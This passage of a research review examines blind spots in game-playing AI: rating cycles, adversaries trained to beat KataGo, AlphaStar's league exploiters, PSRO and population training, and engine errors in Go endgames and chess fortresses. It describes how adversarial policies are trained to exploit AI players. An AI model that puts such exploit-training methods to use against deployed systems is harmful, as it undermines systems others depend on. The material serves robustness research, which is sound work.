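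Part of the evidence is a proof that games such as Go contain enormous cycles. Two Go players could identify themselves through a code in their early moves, then play to win or lose according to a prearranged table. Half a board can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are contrived and weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

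The evidence for the shape comes from experiments. For each of several small board games, the researchers assembled roughly 1,000 simple search programs, including some that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium from the table of results and put every program in it into a top cluster. Then they removed that cluster and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster indicates that many programs beat one another in cycles, and the largest clusters appeared at middling strength. Agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, showed a similar pattern.

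These experiments could hardly have revealed a weakness like KataGo's. They covered Go only on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, which are too small for large rings, and none of the board-game programs had been trained to beat another program. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same shape in human games. But both grouped players by rating, so an adversary with a low rating would be grouped with novices, and its win over a champion would be averaged with their results.

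According to Wang and colleagues, the hypothesis implies that results involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but they report significant non-transitivity. One could reply that the adversary is a novice. Two of the three players in the cycle are far weaker than KataGo, so the cycle doesn't show non-transitivity among superhuman players.

The reply works if strength means average results, but not if it means position in the clusters that Czarnecki and colleagues use. Consider a pool of KataGo, the adversary, a human professional and a novice. KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the equilibrium includes all three. The novice also beats the adversary, but does no better than the professional against anyone, so the equilibrium leaves the novice out. The adversary is therefore in the top cluster with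 KataGo, and the novice is one cluster below.

The Go result doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which rules out large cycles only near perfect play. The right mixture of players from a higher cluster at least breaks even against a lower cluster, but a single player from the higher cluster can still lose badly to a weaker one. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce very weak strategies that nevertheless beat their assigned opponents. A program that beats every human isn't necessarily near the tip, and the hypothesis offers no practical way to check, since finding the program's true height would require searching the whole game.

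### When do ratings predict well?

Ratings work well for ordinary games between ordinary opponents. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results and rejected it on all of them. It then compared how well different systems predicted the next game. The table gives the average cross-entropy penalty for five of the sets, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. TrueSkill also ranks players on a single scale. Vector ratings give each player several numbers and can represent cycles.

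| Results | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Vector ratings | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not given |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

A system that rates players on a single scale did best in StarCraft, tennis and Go, where each player had relatively few games. Systems that use more numbers per player can describe more, but they need more games to estimate those numbers. The extra numbers helped in Hearthstone, where the data covered only 27 competitors and included enough games to estimate them. They made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from language models.

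Cycles can also appear by chance in small samples. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among language models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two on average. The adversary's wins over KataGo are far too one-sided to be due to chance.

Ratings are unreliable when they come from too narrow a set of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a chess network rated 1,890 from games against one weakened version of the Stockfish engine. Another program, Otter, was rated 2,021 in the same way, so the network should have scored about 32% against Otter, but it scored 56.1%. Otter had narrowly beaten the weakened Stockfish, which had beaten the network, so the three form a cycle, though a much milder one than KataGo's.

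Many current leaderboards still rate each player with one number. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 language models across ten games this way, and lists as a limitation its assumption that each model has a single level of strength. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings but quite different strengths. Opus won 54 of 68 games across the board games other than chess, while Sol won 118 of 200 at poker.

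To save money, their system schedules fewer games between two models when one already seems clearly stronger. Pairs at least 500 points apart played only 15.5% of the maximum number of games, or about six where the maximum was 40. Six games are enough to notice an upset as lopsided as the adversary's wins over KataGo, but a low-rated model that beat the leader 60% of the time could easily go unnoticed.

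### Can a better rating system predict an exploit?

Recent rating systems handle known cycles better. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) gives players categories as well as ratings, and learns from each game which categories counter which. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) fits the transitive and cyclic parts together and uses players' known traits to help explain the cycles. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) addresses a different problem by keeping ratings unchanged when someone adds copies of a player.

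A rating system that allows for cycles could learn that ring attackers tend to beat programs that misjudge rings, but only from enough games in which this happened. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues warn that a player who seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, the system would have had no known games from this cycle, and it would have ranked KataGo above every human, as Elo did.

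## Does training against a population of exploiters remove blind spots?

Rating systems describe exploits that someone has already found. Developers can instead search for exploits during training by keeping a population of opponents and training some of them only to beat the main player. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, this way in 2019. Population training has produced stronger players that forget less of what they have learned. But when researchers trained new attackers against population-trained players in smaller games, the attackers still won.

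### Why the newest version is not enough

A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by training only to beat its latest version cycles endlessly through the three hands. Each version beats the previous one in every round, so a developer who compares successive versions sees a perfect win rate, but the program never improves and its exploitability stays at 1.

Fictitious play avoids this by answering the average of all past choices. Starting from rock, and switching hands whenever two are equally good, it chooses

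rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper.

After these ten rounds, the average is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, which has an exploitability of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the average's exploitability is 0.01. The latest choice is still a single hand that an opponent could beat every time, so to use the average, a developer has to keep the old versions or train a network to imitate their mixture.

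### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives equal weight to every past strategy, including the poor ones from early in training. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a strategy, usually one that a neural network computes, and an oracle is any procedure that supplies a best response. PSRO starts with one random policy per player and repeats four steps:

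1. Play each policy in one player's population against each policy in the other's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it. In the standard version, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, which gives each policy a probability.
3. For each player, freeze the opponent's population and train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
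4. Add the new policies to the populations.

If σ(τ) is the probability of drawing opponent τ, step 3 looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ σ(τ) u(π, τ).

If PSRO starts rock-paper-scissors with only rock in its population, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that, so PSRO stops.

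Different rules in step 2 turn PSRO into older methods. Giving all the weight to the latest policy produces the endless cycle, and equal weights produce fictitious play. Using the small game's equilibrium with exact best responses gives the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the game is finite, two-player and zero-sum. If some strategy does better against the current mixture than the small game's value, it can't already be in the population, so the population grows. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so eventually no strategy does better for either player, and the mixture is then an equilibrium of the full game.

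This guarantee puts no useful limit on how long training takes. Even in rock-paper-scissors, the population must include every strategy, and Go has far too many strategies to list. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games have equilibria that mix relatively few strategies, so training may need fewer strategies in practice than in the worst case.

The guarantee no longer holds when best responses are learned. Training may fail to find a policy that beats the mixture even though one exists, and PSRO may then stop with a blind spot intact. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* notes that the reinforcement learning in step 3 needs a lot of data and may not find a good response in a complex task. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, because it requires games between every pair of policies. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the main source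 of the method's computation.

A response trained against an equilibrium mixture also gets no training in situations that the mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population at least a small probability in the mixture.

In tests on Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, PSRO and a faster, parallel approximation of it initially reduced exploitability faster than a neural-network version of fictitious play. They then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. However, PSRO and its approximation won more than fictitious play against a fixed set of opponents. A developer would therefore have picked fictitious play over PSRO if they cared more about the worst case than about average results.

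Another experiment measured how much agents overfit to the opponent they train with. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with light beams. On one small map, pairs that had trained together scored about 30 points between them per game. Pairs whose members came from separate runs of the same training scored 20, a loss of 34%. On a harder map the loss was 72%. The parallel version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

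### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Many army types counter one another, so cycles are common. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games and then trained in a league with three types of agent.

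The main agents, which are meant to play humans, spent 35% of their training games in self-play, 50% against all past players in the league, and 15% against past opponents that had become hard for them to beat.

Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents. They play the same role as the adversaries that beat KataGo, but here the victim keeps learning and trains against frozen copies of its attackers. A copy of an exploiter joins the league once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. The exploiter then restarts from the network that imitates humans and looks for a weakness again.

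League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league, but they can also be easy to beat themselves, since no main exploiter targets them.

To choose among past opponents, the league gives more games to those that still win. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, that opponent's weight is

(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2, and the agent beats three opponents in 99%, 90% and 50% of games. The third opponent then gets 96% of the games. Fictitious play would give it a third of them and spend most of the rest on opponents the agent already beats. The weighting matters for exploits in particular, because a rare but strong counter-strategy barely affects an average over hundreds of opponents.

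The full league had three main agents (one for each of the game's three races, or factions), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of the 12 trained on 32 specialised processors for 44 days, so exploiters used three-quarters of the processors. Training produced almost 900 frozen players.

### How much did the exploiters help?

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league on one map with one race. A league of main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. They also compared the leagues by having each one play its equilibrium mixture, and the score rose from 6% to 35% and then 62% with the same additions. They treat this score as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only the players in the leagues. A new attacker might find a strategy that none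 of those players had tried.

Even without exploiters, adding weighted games against past versions to self-play helped the agent remember how to beat them. Over the course of training, the agent's win rate against the past version that gave it the most trouble averaged 71% with this mixture, compared with 46% with pure self-play. The Elo ratings barely reflected the difference, at 1,540 for the mixture and 1,519 for pure self-play.

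In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful as training went on. The main agents also improved against opponents that the researchers had trained separately to follow particular human strategies. Both results suggest the main agents became more robust. The first is weaker evidence, because each exploiter had limited time before it started again, and a longer attack might have succeeded.

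The league's results also contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter, counting only cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Only about 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Ratings therefore describe the main agents fairly well and the exploiters badly, much as they describe ordinary Go programs better than the adversaries trained to beat them.

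### What happened when AlphaStar played people?

AlphaStar's final agents were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races on the game's public server, above 99.8% of ranked players. They played only 30 games per race, under anonymous accounts, and their wins and losses closely matched the results expected from their ratings.

These games were a poor test for blind spots. An opponent who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar could not prepare against it or try the same trick twice, and Vinyals and colleagues say the games do not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, told the magazine that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

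In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. MaNa then won a live game in January 2019 against a prototype restricted to a human-like camera view. Jeffrey's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* reports that MaNa had found a weakness. Viewers on a StarCraft forum noticed that the program reacted the same way each time MaNa raided it by air transport. One game against a prototype is weak evidence about the final agents, but it shows that anonymous matchmaking would miss weaknesses that a player finds by adapting to the program.

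### OpenAI Five had no exploiters

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2, is a partial comparison because no agent trained solely to beat it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Past versions that it kept beating gradually dropped out of the selection. The aim was to stop the program from forgetting how to handle a variety of opponents.

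In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days to find out whether creative play could exploit it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Players had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing, but its win rate without those games was still 99%.

Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and its losses were unevenly spread. One team won ten games and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Those four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 losses. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have worked out how to beat the bot. An unsigned article, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, says that the team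 with ten wins consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking in several places at once.

Skill explains part of this. GamesBeat reports that most of the players who beat OpenAI Five belonged to the game's top rank. The public results don't show whether the winning teams found a weakness or were simply very good, since either would produce the same record. They also don't show that training against exploiters would have helped, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played different games under different conditions.

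OpenAI's follow-up gives a much higher estimate of exploitability. A second agent, trained from scratch with about a fifth of the computation, won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If the two sides of the game are equally strong, OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The second agent was trained to play Dota 2 well rather than to beat OpenAI Five specifically, so it probably won through general strength. Nothing in OpenAI Five's record against the public suggested that it could lose so heavily.

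### New attackers against population-trained agents

To test whether training against a population removes blind spots, researchers have to freeze the trained player and attack it again. Gleave and colleagues proposed population training as a remedy after their lying-down robots beat agents trained by self-play. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested the idea in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained a protagonist against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then trained new adversaries against the frozen protagonist.

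One of the games was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning against agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents. The benefit grew with population size, but more slowly at larger sizes.

Every opponent trained for as long as the protagonist, so training one protagonist against 80 opponents took 81 times the computation of training a single agent, or about 2 billion steps in total. This defense roughly doubled the training needed for an attack, from about 15 million steps to nearly 30 million. But as a share of the computation used to train the victim, including its opponents, the attack fell from about 60% to about 1.5%.

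Adversaries that trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' average results got worse after 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable adversary training. On these figures, training against a population delays the first successful attack but doesn't clearly protect against an attacker that trains for longer.

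Population training worked better in the second game, Simple Push. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The researchers added a channel that let the agents send each other meaningless symbols. A perfect player would ignore the symbols, but adversaries succeeded against self-play agents only when the channel existed, presumably by using it to confuse them. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and larger populations did not help further. An adversary then had to train for at least as long as its victim to do better than an ordinary opponent, and its advantage was small even after training twice as long.

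Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game offers than on how many positions it has. Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more. This explanation fits the results from both games, but two games are too few to test it.

### Street Fighter and the limits of a higher rating

Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares five training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II. Every agent started from a network trained against the game's built-in opponent. Ding then froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an exploiter against each agent until the exploiter stopped improving. The table leaves out one method, a variant of independent learning with similar results. Each pair of figures is for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

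| Training method | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning (current opponent only) | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training took about 14 times as many steps as independent learning. It raised the best rating by 600 points on the left side and about 340 on the right, but the exploiters still won 94% of games on both sides. Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO improve robustness. That holds compared with training against the built-in opponent alone, but the differences from independent learning are small, inconsistent and roughly within the variation between training runs.

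People could exploit the agents too. The agents defended themselves sensibly against some human attacks, but people beat them "rather consistently" with simple strategies, such as a defensive crouch with well-timed low kicks.

The study provides limited evidence about superhuman programs because its agents were weak and trained on a single server, a tiny fraction of AlphaStar's hardware. The built-in opponent, rated 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right, beat most of them. A larger league might have done better.

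The test was also somewhat unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play. Their theoretical guarantees apply to a mixture of policies, but Ding attacked individual policies. A player who always plays the same hand in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten every time, even if that hand was drawn from the optimal mixture. Lanctot and colleagues saw a related effect in Laser Tag, where using only the last policy instead of the mixture increased the loss from overfitting on two of three maps. Developers who release one agent from a population lose part of the population's protection, at least in games where good play has to be unpredictable.

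### Would a league fix KataGo?

Go doesn't require unpredictable play, so a single Go program could in principle keep everything a league taught it. But none of these population experiments used Go, so they don't show whether a league at KataGo's scale would remove KataGo's trouble with rings. The closest test is Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defense. Their victim kept playing itself and trained against one current adversary at a time, rather than a group of exploiters looking for different weaknesses at once.

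The nine adversaries took 5,114 V100-days to train, or about 570 each. At that rate, a league with eighty adversaries would need roughly 45,000 V100-days for them, slightly more than the entire training of KataGo's May 2024 network.

Starting each adversary from the previous one, as Tseng and colleagues did, saves computation, but it may also explain why the adversaries kept attacking rings. AlphaStar reset its main exploiters to a human-imitating network after each attempt so that they would try something new. A Go adversary that starts from scratch has to learn much more before it can beat its target. The original cyclic adversary, which started from random weights, took 2,223 V100-days to train, so training eighty like it would take more than four times the computation used to train KataGo.

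## How often do the strongest programs err when nobody is trying to trick them?

Game programs also make mistakes when no adversary is looking for them. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when a strong Go program plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. Under perfect play, every game would have the same result, so the program must make mistakes in some of them.

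Self-play results don't show how many mistakes a program makes or where it makes them. To count mistakes, researchers need positions whose correct moves they can prove. The studies below mostly count a move as a mistake if it worsens the result that perfect play would give, for example by turning a win into a draw. A move that only delays a certain win doesn't count.

### An early surprise in Awari

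Awari is an African board game in which players move seeds around a ring of pits and try to capture more than half the seeds. John Romein and Henri Bal solved it in 2002 by computing the best move and the outcome for every possible position, of which there are 889,063,398,406 according to Science News. They could then check the moves of Marvin and Softwari, two champion-level programs that had competed at the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

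Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KATAGO* that Marvin chose a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%, although people had assumed that both programs were almost perfect. The programs are too old for us to infer much about modern ones from these figures, but the results show how easily experts can overestimate a program when they have nothing stronger to compare it with.

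### Chess endgames with few pieces

Endgame tablebases list the result with perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-built chess program in the style of AlphaZero. They compared a strong network with one from very early in training. The table shows how often each made a mistake across 20.6 million positions from six kinds of four-piece endgame.

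| Network | No search | 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endgames. These averages give every position equal weight, whether or not it would come up in a real game, and the error rate is higher in some kinds of position. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, which are rare because the queen usually wins, the strong network erred 2% of the time without search and 0.03% of the time with 400 playouts.

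Even this small search corrected every mistake at a decision depth below 35. Haque, Husna and colleagues use decision depth to measure how far away a mistake's consequences are. In a won position, it is the number of moves to checkmate, counting both players' moves. In a drawn position, it is the longest that a losing move could delay checkmate.

A small search can also replace a good move with a worse one. In one position, the network's policy slightly favoured a winning pawn move, but the search chose a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the resulting position. The search settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 playouts. In another position, both the policy and the search favoured a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 playouts to find a win. In the endgames that Haque and colleagues analysed, deeper search eventually corrected such errors.

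*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added some five-piece endgames and Stockfish, which uses a much smaller neural network and a different kind of search. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Both did badly with a bishop and knight against a pawn, where Stockfish misplayed 7.5% of the draws and Leela 3.6%.

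At full strength, the programs probably err less often than these rates suggest, because the researchers set both to a rating of 2,850 to make the comparison fair. In four endgames where the two had clearly differed, a search of up to 400 positions again greatly reduced both programs' mistakes.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Nobody can build similar tables for Go, because the board fills up instead of emptying. Some Go endgames can still be solved exactly, because safe stones divide the board into separate areas. A solver solves each area separately and combines the results, which takes far less computation than searching the whole board.

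Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 such problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used modified versions of these problems, in which the areas are more clearly separated. They made a third set by letting the solver play out nine of the modified problems and saving the position after each move. A fourth set consists of simplified versions of a single problem. The table shows how often two KataGo networks chose a correct move.

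| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35% | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With the strong network and search, KataGo's error rate ranges from 0.3% to 26%, depending on the positions. The hardest problems have only one or two correct moves, while many positions in the easier sets have between four and ten. Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems also depend on unusually fine distinctions, so KataGo surely errs less often in the endgames of ordinary games.

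More search didn't reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the two sets of 22 problems. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

In one problem, White's only winning move is K1. KataGo's policy gave K1 a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Even with more than 200,000 visits, the search kept switching among the three losing moves instead of settling on K1. It put White's chance of winning at around 30 to 34%, although White can force a win. In another problem, KataGo found a winning move at around 1,600 visits and later abandoned it for a losing one. Its estimates were high for both winning and losing moves, so extra visits did little to help it tell them apart.

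KataGo also played White against the solver from 120 of the positions in the third set, all of them won for White. It won 109 games and lost 11, a success rate of 90.8%, whereas the solver won all 120 when it played White. (The published paper gives KataGo's search as 500 visits, while the slides of the 2024 talk give 100.)

Small error rates add up over a game. With 100 visits, KataGo erred in 1.7% of its decisions in these positions. If one error loses the game, a player with that error rate has almost a 10% chance of losing over six decisions. This is only a rough comparison, because the errors are not independent. The 120 starting positions come from nine problems, so one difficult position could account for several of the losses.

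### Revised openings on a small board

The 9-by-9 board gives some evidence about the opening, where no solver can help. KataGo's opening books for this board store millions of positions, with evaluations based on a very large amount of search. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares the newest books with those of 2024, after an expansion that made the files about 70% larger.

Most of the lines that the old books considered draws are still evaluated as draws. Other evaluations changed a lot, especially for moves that had looked nearly drawn but slightly worse than the best choice. One move instead improved from probably losing to a doubtful draw. Many positions changed from a win to a loss, but all of these seem to lie deep in the books, and according to the announcement, no major opening is known to have been refuted.

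The revisions prove that some of the old evaluations were wrong or at least far too confident. The main lines stayed stable, but this is weaker evidence that they are right, because KataGo produced both sets of books. If KataGo consistently misjudges some kind of position, a larger book may repeat the error.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 on the full board while trying to play well rather than to trick it. Shin had a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had little time to compute. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in an interview in *go lives*, that Shin's wins had not involved the cyclic attack at all.

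KataGo opened the first game with a strange, distant approach to a corner. Shin took this as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit a weaker opponent. He played too defensively, then overreached in the centre. He resigned after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reports in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

In the second game, Shin chose the "flying knife", a long corner sequence that professionals have memorised with the help of AI. It filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin later told reporters that he had thought at one point he was losing, according to 羊城晚报. He won by 4.5 points, then won a calmer third game by 11.5.

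观察者网 puts Shin's initial lead at 18.5 points. Suppose that, compared with perfect play, Shin then loses s points over the game and KataGo loses k. Shin's winning margin is

18.5 − s + k.

Shin therefore lost 7 more points than KataGo in the third game and 14 more in the second. The score gives only this difference, not how many points each player lost. If KataGo played the third game perfectly, Shin lost 7 points in 221 moves, but if KataGo lost 10, Shin lost 17. The 18.5 is also only an estimate.

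Morse guesses that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, and perhaps within 7 or 8 points. He values a stone at about 14 points. He bases this guess on how narrowly the best programs beat one another. But programs trained in similar ways can share errors, and those errors would not show up in the score. Morse is also describing a perfect player who doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses. A player who knew them could win by far more, as the cyclic adversary did.

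Three games are too few to estimate precisely how often Shin would win under the same conditions. Two wins in three games are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Morse says that professionals win roughly 10% of their casual online games against FineArt at the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, so Shin's chance was probably higher.

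KataGo's settings may have contributed. It has a handicap mode that makes it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent, trained on games between copies with unequal amounts of search. Morse believes this mode was off. He also says that viewers who ran KataGo at home with more search got different moves in the second game, and that the organisers have talked about using stronger settings next year.

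### How costly and how predictable are ordinary errors?

Most of KataGo's known ordinary errors lose few points. In the half-point problems, a one-point error loses the game, but it wouldn't matter in a game that KataGo is winning by ten points. KataGo also seems to give up small local gains when it can win without them. Husna and Müller checked how often it chose the locally best move when one move was clearly best locally. In the simplified problems, the strong network with 100 visits kept the win every time but chose that move only 74% of the time. Morse puts the common errors in top-level play at around a tenth of a point, too small for even the best humans to avoid reliably.

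These errors are partly predictable. Husna and Müller found that KataGo struggles with long corridors (narrow strips of territory) whose values are nearly equal, and that it often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of Go programs. Morse says KataGo's users look for complicated life-and-death positions that it misreads, so that its developers can train it on them.

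Patterns in chess mistakes are harder to generalise from one endgame to another. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of the mistakes Stockfish made without search came in positions where the pawn was under attack, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. But in six of the other seven endgames that Sadmine and colleagues examined this way, an attacked pawn was less common among the mistakes than among the correct moves, so Stockfish doesn't seem to have a general tendency to overlook the chance to capture a last pawn.

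Rarity may be a better predictor of errors. In queen-against-rook endgames, Leela's network without search erred more often at decision depths that few positions have, and the other four-piece endgames showed a similar pattern. This fits the explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings, though Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebases rather than in Leela's training games.

A small error is rarely worth steering the game towards, even when it is predictable. An opponent who gave up ten points to reach a corridor endgame would gain perhaps one point from KataGo's mistake there and still lose.

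## Which positions do chess engines still misjudge?

Chess engines can misjudge some rare positions by the value of a queen, while most of KataGo's ordinary errors in Go lose a point or less. The best-known cases are fortresses, where the side with far more material cannot break through but the engine still rates that side as winning. A weaker opponent can sometimes use a fortress to draw. In Go, a weak player can win regularly with the ring attack, but no comparable attack is known against full-strength chess engines.

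### Hiding a loss beyond the search limit

Early engines searched every line to a fixed number of half-moves (turns by one player), then scored the final position, mostly by counting material. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting error the horizon effect.

Suppose an engine searches four half-moves ahead and its bishop will be captured on the fourth. If it first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, those two extra half-moves delay the bishop's capture until the sixth, beyond the end of the search. The engine's score then counts only the lost pawn, which is better than losing a bishop, so it gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop anyway.

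ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* gives an example from Berliner's thesis in which Black's pawns will trap White's bishop. Any human player can see this at once, but engines of that period searched only about three half-moves ahead.

Modern engines reduce the problem by searching further in unsettled positions. The Chessprogramming wiki lists quiescence search, which follows captures past the normal limit until the position is calm, and extra depth after a check as standard remedies. Neither helps with a danger that builds up through quiet moves. When preparing for a 2004 world championship game against Peter Leko, Vladimir Kramnik relied on an engine's favourable evaluation of a line. Leko had let an engine run for longer and knew the line gave him a winning attack.

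### A queen that cannot get in

Deeper search does much less to help engines judge fortresses correctly. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) analyses a position in which White's knight can take Black's queen. All the leading engines of the time took it. A pawn recaptures, and three moves later the pawns are locked together across the whole board. White has a queen against a bishop, but the queen has no way into Black's half, so Black can move the king back and forth until the game is drawn.

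Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, put White 6.74 to 6.80 pawns ahead at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves, but the true result is a draw. The engines threw away a win by choosing to take the queen. White could instead have won with a slow plan, bringing the king and knight round to capture a pawn.

People can make the same mistake. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) traces the position to a 1970 game between Petrosian and Hazai. Black was losing and offered the queen as a last trap, and White took it.

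The engine's score stays high because no line it examines reaches the draw. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move. That draw is 100 half-moves away, and every line of 20 half-moves ends with White still far ahead in material. A player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but a queen has so many squares available that White can avoid repetition for a long time.

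Guid and Bratko found that scores in won positions normally rise as the search gets deeper, because the engine finds ways to make progress. In twelve fortresses, the scores of Rybka and another engine, Houdini, stopped changing beyond a certain depth. A flat score is a useful warning, but it shows only that the engine hasn't found a way to make progress. In another position with flat scores, White can win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka didn't recommend this at any depth up to 30 under its normal settings. When Guid and Bratko made it score every legal move exactly, it recommended the sacrifice from depth 17.

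### The Penrose position

In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position meant to defeat computers but not people. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has a king and four pawns. Black's own pawns trap the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

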